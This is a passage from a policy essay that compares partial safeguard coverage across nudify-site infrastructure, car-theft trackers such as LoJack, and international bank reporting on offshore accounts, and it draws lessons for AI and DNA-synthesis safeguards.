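A nudify service won't adopt a safeguard that would end its business, but it needs other companies to host its site, register its domain name, sign in its users and process their payments. Many nudify sites depend on the same few firms. ISD examined 181 sites in 2026, and *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, examined 85 in 2025.

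| Service | Firm | Nudify sites using it | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 (about 58%) | ISD |
| Hosting | Vercel | 28 of 181 (about 16%) | ISD |
| Registration of the web address | Namecheap | 65 of 181 (36%) | ISD |
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 (73%) | Lakatos and Mantzarlis |
| Sign-in | Google | 53 of 85 (62%) | Lakatos and Mantzarlis |

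ISD doesn't suggest that these firms know what their customers are doing. There are also fewer operators than sites. ISD looked closely at 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each seemed to have a single owner.

These figures show a dependence like that of cloud companies on Nvidia's chips, but a web host is much easier to replace than an AI chip. ISD warns that the operators can move quickly to other providers, and that some already keep spare addresses. If Cloudflare refused them all, its competitors would have to refuse them too, so partial coverage would also be a problem among infrastructure providers. Still, losing one provider can close a site for good, as appears to have happened to MrDeepfakes, which also lost its data.

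Pressure through payment firms works best on businesses that want to look respectable. Civitai changed its rules under such pressure, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that it also turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream processor withdrew. Nudify sites have less reputation to lose. Of the 181 sites ISD examined, 39 displayed Square's name, 25 Stripe's and 20 PayPal's, but ISD didn't check whether the sites could take payments through them. On the sites it studied closely, card payments often passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to notice and cut off the merchant.

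Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, but display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites ISD studied, and social media another 3.6%. Blocking ads would therefore do little to reduce those sites' traffic directly, though it might keep some people from learning that the tools exist. Search engines brought 25% of visits, about 40 million in three months, so removing the sites from search results would probably deter more casual users than blocking ads would.

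Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Violations can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such tools off their services, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

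An early audit by the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis found little change. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarizes a report in *WIRED*, says that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten. Eight removed some of her clothes, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. The only safeguard they found was a checkbox confirming that she had consented. The audit came too early to test enforcement, but it gives a baseline for measuring whether traffic falls once national authorities begin to act.

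## Car-theft trackers

In some American cities, a few cars carry a hidden tracking device, and thieves can't tell which ones. In Mexico, Ford put the same device in models that it named in its advertising. Economists measured theft in both countries, so this is one of the few cases where hidden and visible coverage can be compared using real data. Nudify sites are closer to the visible case, because anyone looking for one can see that it has no safeguard.

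LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards. It sits in one of about twenty possible places in a car, and nothing on the outside shows that the car has one. After the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall.

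LoJack doesn't stop anyone from driving the car away, so its effectiveness at denial is zero, and the simple formula for protection would give zero at any level of coverage. LoJack can reduce theft only through monitoring and deterrence.

### Hidden trackers in American cities

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured LoJack's effect on theft in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. According to *Lojack*, lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. The data also included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, which affect theft too. LoJack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994; many of the cities therefore never had it during the study period. Dealers put the device only in new cars, so five years after LoJack entered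 a city, only about 2% of cars there had it.

Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state. They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. Other kinds of crime didn't change appreciably, so thieves don't seem to have turned to burglary or robbery. The fall outside the central cities also suggests that thieves didn't move to the suburbs.

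These estimates differ from the raw changes in theft that people often quote alongside them. After LoJack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These raw figures also include the effects of the many other things that were changing crime quickly in those years.

Even with data from 57 cities, it was hard to separate LoJack's effect on car theft from the effect of car theft on LoJack's adoption. People buy more protection where theft is common, and regulators also respond to theft, as the column *Property Is Theft* points out. Cities with LoJack had 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, while the average for all the cities was 12.

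The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) cites the American study as finding that 2% coverage cuts theft by 60%. The estimate of one theft prevented for every three devices implies a much smaller effect. If a city has one car for every two residents, 1,000 residents own 500 cars, and 2% coverage means 10 devices. Those would prevent about 3.3 of the 18 thefts, or 18%. Both figures could be right if the first few devices prevented far more thefts than later ones, but even 18% would be a large reduction for a safeguard on 2% of cars.

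In *Freakonomics of Car Theft* (2007), Ayres guesses that LoJack also stops many owners from faking thefts. He had ridden with police in New Haven as they tracked a stolen car to the house of the owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, didn't know about the transmitter, and had arranged the theft to collect the insurance. Such deterrence probably explains little of the fall in total theft, though, because only about 2% of owners had the device.

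Most of the benefit of LoJack went to people other than the buyer. The average theft cost about $4,000 without LoJack and $1,000 with it. At 18 thefts per 500 cars, an uninsured owner would save about $108 a year, and an insured owner would save less. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) puts the benefit to others at more than $1,300 a year per device, about a third of the cost of a $4,000 theft. These figures fit the study's finding that buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit.

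Massachusetts encourages people to buy car-theft trackers by requiring insurers to give a discount of at least 25% to owners who have both an anti-theft device and a recovery system such as LoJack. Unlike a public list of DNA companies that screen their orders, the discount rewards adopters without showing anyone which targets to avoid.

### Why 2% might be enough

A professional thief steals many cars, and a tracker in any one of them can lead the police to him. If a share $c$ of cars have trackers and he steals $n$ cars at random, the chance that at least one has a tracker is

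$$1 - (1 - c)^n$$

If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 100 cars a year at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one tracked car that year. Doubling coverage to 4% raises that chance only to 98%, so the first trackers installed matter most.

Trackers can give protection at much lower coverage than refusals can. A tracker has to be in only one of the cars that a thief steals, whereas every supplier that a misuser tries has to refuse him. The case for 80% coverage of DNA screening cites LoJack as a precedent for hidden coverage, but LoJack needed far less than 80%.

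One difficulty with this explanation is that LoJack adds few arrests overall. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack, but if 2% of stolen cars have it, the average chance of arrest per theft rises by only 4%. For theft to fall by half, the extra arrests would have to catch people who are unusually important to car theft. Cook and MacDonald think they did, because LoJack leads police to professional thieves and the owners of "chop shops", where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. These people may be very active and otherwise unlikely to be caught. LoJack led police to break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. This account is plausible, but it makes the 60% figure look high.

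### Publicly known models in Mexico

LoJack entered Mexico through an exclusive agreement with Ford. Ford started with its Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001, then added three states around Mexico City in 2002. By 2003, nine Ford models came with the device in those four states. Buyers paid nothing extra and got a year of the tracking service free. Ford dealers advertised the models heavily, so thieves could know which cars to avoid. In the simple model, $v$, the chance that a misuser can pick out an unprotected target, was close to 1.

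Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The usual method would compare states that had the device with states that didn't. But if thieves move to the second group, theft rises there, and the comparison makes the device look better than it is. Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own past, using the equation below in slightly simplified form:

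$$E[\text{thefts}] = \text{cars sold} \times \exp(\gamma + f(t) + \delta + \beta)$$

The term $\gamma$ is the usual risk for a given model in a given state, $f(t)$ is the state's trend over time, and $\delta$ is the effect of a car's age. $\beta$ is the change when LoJack arrived, estimated separately for four groups of cars. A $\beta$ of −0.66 means that theft fell by 48%, because $e^{-0.66} - 1 \approx -0.48$.

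| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Change | Change in thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack, in the four states | 247 | −48% | −119 |
| Same models without LoJack, in other states | 42 | +52% | +22 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −8% (not clear) | −298 (not clear) |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +5% (not clear) | +42 (not clear) |

The insurers' records include stolen cars that the police later recovered, so the fall of 119 means that fewer cars were stolen. The 22 extra thefts elsewhere equal 18% of that fall.

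The method depends on nothing else having changed the theft of these models at the same time, and several checks support this assumption. Theft of the models had been flat before the programme. Ford's executives said they had wanted to sell more cars, not to reduce theft, though the models' market shares did not rise. The increase elsewhere also fits displacement, since theft of the unprotected Fords rose by 156% in states within 320 kilometres, with no clear change farther away.

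Thieves apparently looked for the same models because they were stealing for parts. A buyer who needs a Windstar door can't use one from a Volkswagen. This limited how much theft shifted to other cars, because the nearest substitute was often in another state.

### How firm the 18% is

*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier version of the same study, reached a very different conclusion. It found that theft of the protected cars fell by 55%, or 152 thefts a year, but described "an almost total displacement" to neighbouring states, which made the programme look like a waste of money for society as a whole.

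Much of the difference comes from car models that never had LoJack. The 2008 paper estimated about 80 extra thefts a year of these cars in the states bordering the four with LoJack, compared with about 21 of the Ford models. It also found increases in the next ring of states out. The published version used a shorter period, nine Ford models instead of 13 and a different statistical model, and it no longer found a clear increase in thefts of other makes.

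Some theft may still have moved to other makes, even though the result was unclear. The margin of error for other models in the four states runs from about 760 fewer thefts a year to 165 more, and the upper figure is larger than the 119 thefts that the device prevented. The 18% therefore covers only the displacement that the study could measure, and the total could be higher. Or other makes may have become safer too, as they did in the United States. By the published estimates, most of the prevented thefts did not move elsewhere, even though thieves knew which cars to avoid.

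The American and Mexican results differ mainly in what happened to unprotected cars. In the United States, thieves had to treat any car as a risk, so the device also protected people who didn't buy it. In Mexico, the device made unprotected Fords in other states more likely to be stolen. If only the two clear changes count, Mexico had 97 fewer thefts a year, about 2% of the nearly 5,000 across all four groups. The estimated reductions in total theft in the United States are many times larger, although only about 2% of cars there had the device.

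Hidden coverage is the most natural explanation, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. The two countries had different police forces and markets for stolen parts. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happened at gunpoint.

Mexico also offers a small test of partial coverage within one country. Only 60% of owners paid about $100 to keep the tracking service after the free year, and thieves couldn't see which owners had. Thefts were 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second. So 60% coverage protected nearly as well as 100%, as the formula for repeat thieves would predict. But Gonzalez-Navarro acknowledges that thieves may not have known the service could lapse.

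### Compulsory devices and other crimes

Visible protection can also work well when nearly every new product has it. From 1998, the European Union required new cars to have immobilizers, which stop the engine from starting without the right electronic key. *The engine immobilizer*, a working paper on the Netherlands, estimated that they cut the risk of theft by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for displacement to cars without them. Auto Express, in *What is an immobiliser and does my car have one?*, gives the figure published in 2016 as about 40%. Thieves could still choose older cars, but there were fewer of those every year as they wore out, which doesn't happen in the same way with unprotected AI models.

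Better locks seem to have discouraged casual thieves most. Cook and MacDonald report that the juvenile share of car-theft arrests in the United States fell from 44% in 1994 to 25% in 2006, more steeply than the juvenile share of arrests for other property crimes. Many young thieves were joyriders, who took whatever car was easy to steal. The remaining professionals adapted, and some now copy the signal from a keyless car's key.

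Studies of other crimes also suggest that displacement is usually partial. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as locks, cameras and better lighting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. Cook and MacDonald add that when crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

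Researchers saw some displacement in 26% of observations, but that figure doesn't measure how much crime moved. Researchers can also miss displacement if they look in the wrong place. In Mexico, researchers who studied only the four LoJack states would have found none.

### Where AI misuse differs

LoJack works best against repeat offenders, such as professional car thieves. Similarly, even a few AI providers that monitor accounts and report crimes could eventually expose a scammer who uses AI models every day. But if someone needs only one DNA order, then at 2% coverage the chance that it reaches a company that would report him is 2%.

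A car thief also risks arrest by local police, who can follow the tracker's signal to a garage. Many people who misuse AI work from another country under a false name, and some work for a government that protects them. An AI provider that detects misuse can close the account, but that deters much less than prison does.

Car thieves in Mexico needed time to switch targets, because they had to find the right model in another state and move it or its parts to a buyer. An AI user whose request is refused can switch to another model within minutes, often to one that works just as well. Displacement in AI is therefore likely to be well above 18% wherever users know of an adequate model without safeguards.

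AI safeguards are also harder to hide. A thief can't find out whether a car has LoJack without stealing it, but anyone can ask an AI model a forbidden question and see whether it refuses. Silent monitoring, in which the provider watches for signs of crime without showing the user what it has noticed, is closer to LoJack. Providers would have to publicize that some of them do this, because LoJack scared thieves only once they had heard of it. They would also have to let some harmful requests through, as LoJack lets the thief drive away. That may be acceptable for a stolen car, which the police will probably recover, but not for instructions that could help someone start a pandemic.

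## Bank reporting and offshore accounts

When banks report their foreign customers to tax authorities, they make people who hide money abroad easier to catch, much as LoJack does with car thieves, but they don't stop anyone from hiding it. Governments extended this reporting in stages, from a patchwork of treaties in 2009 to more than 100 countries and territories by 2018. Banks reported their total foreign deposits throughout, so economists could measure what happened at both low and high coverage.

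People generally owe tax at home on interest and dividends from anywhere in the world. A French bank reports its customers' income to the French tax office, so a French saver can't easily hide it. A Swiss bank used to report nothing, so French officials knew only what the saver chose to declare. The saver could legally own the account but was required to declare the income. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that tax authorities had no reports of 90% to 95% of offshore financial wealth in 2007–08.

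Tax authorities can exchange information on request or automatically. To make a request, an official has to name a taxpayer and give good grounds for suspicion. With automatic exchange, the tax office receives a list of its residents' foreign accounts every year.

### Treaties between pairs of countries

From the late 1990s, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, urged tax havens to sign treaties to exchange information on request, but most refused. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that didn't sign at least 12 treaties. Within five days all had agreed, and they signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

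In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) counted about 1,000 treaties and equivalent legal changes by mid-2011. A full network between 52 havens and the rest of the world would have needed about 11,000, so only about 9% of country pairs were covered. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and those treaties don't help a country like France find its own tax evaders.

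The Bank for International Settlements gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential figures for 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. These showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter. The main equation was

$$\log(\text{deposits}) = \alpha + \beta \times \text{treaty} + \gamma + \theta$$

Here "treaty" is 1 if the two countries have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The term $\gamma$ covers lasting features of the pair, such as distance, and $\theta$ covers events that affect every pair in a given quarter, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.116, which means a treaty cut deposits by about 11%. Johannesen and Zucman assume that tax evaders own about half of the deposits, in which case the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%. Treaties had no effect on the deposits that banks hold with each other, which supports the estimate because those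 deposits have nothing to do with personal tax.

Total deposits in havens nevertheless stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60%. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven with which it had no treaty, but did not raise them in havens with which it already had one.

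These estimates allow a rough calculation of displacement. Suppose French residents keep 10% of their haven deposits in Switzerland. After allowing for movement between havens, a treaty cuts the Swiss deposits by about 14%, or 1.4% of the French total. It also raises French deposits in the other havens by about 1.2%, or 1.1% of the total. About four fifths of the money that leaves Switzerland therefore moves to other havens. By comparison, 18% of the thefts that LoJack prevented in Mexico were displaced.

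The margins of error are wide, and Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the movement between havens when they allowed for yearly changes in each haven. Still, the simple model would predict high displacement. The treaties were public, so evaders could easily see which havens had none. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people had to decide what to do with $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. In a secretly taped conversation, he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information.

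Most evaders didn't move their money, probably because they had little to fear. The United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

### How the United States raised coverage

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), an American law of 2010, requires foreign banks to report their American customers to the US tax authority. Banks that refuse face a withholding tax on payments from the United States. Nearly all financial institutions have agreed to report, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024).

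Other governments then wanted the same information about their own residents, which led the G20 to ask the OECD for a worldwide system (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018, *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*). The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Under the standard, banks identify accounts held by foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax authority, which sends the data each year to the account holders' countries of residence. The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and most of the large havens followed in 2018. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026).

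This history is discouraging for voluntary adoption. A decade of persuasion achieved little because the havens made their money from secrecy, and they changed course only when they faced penalties for refusing. The terms of the threat also mattered. The G20 asked havens to sign a set number of treaties, which they could do by signing with each other, whereas FATCA specified the information that each bank had to supply.

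FATCA worked because international banks need access to American financial markets, just as cloud companies need American-designed chips. No single country has comparable leverage over small DNA companies that sell only in their home countries, or over the operators of nudify sites.

The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and is now the largest gap in its coverage, even though the US threat to penalize foreign banks under FATCA did the most to expand bank reporting. FATCA already gives the United States most of the information it would receive by joining, and the country sends much less in return.

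### Deposits after automatic exchange

Casi, Spengel and Stage compared six havens, including Switzerland and Hong Kong, with other countries between late 2014 and September 2017. After a haven passed its law on the Common Reporting Standard, deposits there by residents of EU and OECD countries fell by 11.9% relative to deposits elsewhere, or about $46 billion. The published version, *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020), puts the fall at 11.5%. Countries first sent data under the standard in September 2017, the last month of the study, so the owners who moved their money must have acted in advance.

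When banks began collecting the data, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to those in other countries that aren't havens. The United States suits people who want secrecy. It exempts much of foreigners' investment income from tax, and its banks don't have to report who is behind a company's account.

The timing suggests that some evaders moved their money to America, but the amount is uncertain. The American increase was larger than the fall in the six havens, so money from those havens can't explain all of it. Some could have come from havens outside the study, such as Singapore, and some could be ordinary business. The data are totals for each pair of countries, so they can't be used to trace a particular deposit.

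### How much is still hidden

The best evidence on tax evasion itself comes from Denmark. Boas and colleagues had access to every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish tax authority, along with tax returns and records of cross-border transfers. They estimated that without automatic exchange, Danes would have kept about 27 billion kroner hidden in accounts in their own names. The table shows what had happened to this money by 2019.

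| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| The owner brought it back to Denmark | 38% |
| The owner left it abroad but declared it | 22% |
| Mostly undeclared, but the tax authority could now find it | 13% |
| Still hidden | 27% |

Automatic exchange therefore closed roughly 70% of the gap, though part of that depends on further audits. Most of the repatriated money belonged to the richest 0.1% of households, so the reform reached the very rich as well as casual evaders with small accounts. This matters because the very rich own a large share of offshore wealth. Oxfam (2026) cites a study of American taxpayers in which the top 0.01% owned 30% of all assets held abroad.

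The 70% figure excludes wealth held through shell companies and trusts, which Boas and colleagues assume is about half of Danish wealth in havens. If automatic exchange had no effect on that half, the overall figure would be about 35%. Denmark also has a capable tax authority, so other countries may achieve less.

Some banks don't report accounts they should. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who clearly had a foreign account because they had sent money to or from their own account abroad two years in a row. After allowing for reports that the tax authority couldn't match to a person, the researchers estimated that about 30% of these people had gone unreported, either because banks failed to comply or because of loopholes.

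Enforcement also differs between havens. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) found that bank transfers from havens to Norway rose after the standard took effect. According to Parrinello, an earlier version found increases of up to 73% where havens enforced the rules strictly, and no response where enforcement was weak. Counting the havens that have formally adopted the standard can therefore greatly overstate protection, as can counting the DNA companies that promised to screen but shipped the influenza fragments anyway.

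Company accounts are the hardest to trace. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of accounts that individuals held directly. In Denmark and Britain, they could identify the owners of only 60% of the companies that exist mainly to hold investments. Leaked records also show that a bank in the Isle of Man could leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and other firms for 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. Clients controlled some of these firms and so were in effect reporting on themselves.

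Parrinello also cites a preliminary estimate that havens report about 40% less wealth than they hold. This is probably a better guide to the worldwide gap than the Danish figure, but it compares reported wealth with a total that economists can only estimate indirectly.

Coverage also depends on where the account holder lives. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate that some form of automatic exchange could cover nearly all the offshore wealth of people in North America, Europe and Central Asia. But the system leaves out 48% of the offshore wealth held by people in the Middle East and North Africa, and 37% of that held by people in sub-Saharan Africa. Many poorer countries can't join because a country has to send data to receive any. For Latin America, nominal coverage by wealth is 76%, but it falls to 44% if money in the United States stays secret.

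Offshore wealth has stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth since 2001. After the 2009 treaties, the flat share was a sign of displacement, because the proportion of Swiss interest that Europeans declared rose no faster in countries with a treaty than in those without one. Under automatic exchange, many owners have left their money abroad and started paying tax on it. Evasion can therefore fall sharply while the share stays flat, so a flat share does not show that the standard failed.

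### From bank accounts to property

The standard covers only financial assets, so an owner can avoid it without changing country by buying a house. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, showed that people did this, using official records of British property purchases by foreign companies. An earlier version, *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (2022), found that purchases rose most among companies from the havens most exposed to the new rules.

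According to Parrinello, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. The total share that moved into other assets is at least that large, because this figure covers only one country's property and leaves out gold and cryptocurrency. It is still far below the four fifths that seems to have moved between havens under the treaties. A house takes longer to buy and sell than a bank account takes to open or close, so it is a poorer substitute for an account than another account would be.

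Britain later required offshore companies that own property there to name their real owners. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) found that property purchases by companies based in tax havens then fell, which suggests that governments can close this kind of gap once they notice it.

Governments plan to start applying similar reporting rules to cryptocurrency and property in 2027 and exchange the first data in 2028. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to the rules for cryptocurrency and 50 to those for property, compared with the 125 that exchange data on bank accounts. Coverage will therefore be incomplete at first, and owners may again be able to keep their assets in a country that doesn't report them.

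### Why AI and DNA are harder

The harm from tax evasion grows with the amount evaded, so Denmark gains from every krone it can tax again, even if a quarter of the money stays hidden. A 70% reduction would be much less reassuring for a risk such as a pandemic, which a single person evading the safeguards could start.

Tax evaders can also stop easily by declaring the money, paying what they owe and keeping the rest, much as film pirates could switch to a legal streaming service. An evader who doesn't stop has to hide the account year after year from the tax authority where he lives, which can fine or prosecute him, whereas someone who needs a single DNA order risks being caught only once.

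Governments also had more time to act than AI safeguards allow. Most large havens began sharing data nine years after the G20's threat, and governments could still tax the money then. Open-weight AI models, by contrast, catch up with hosted ones within months.
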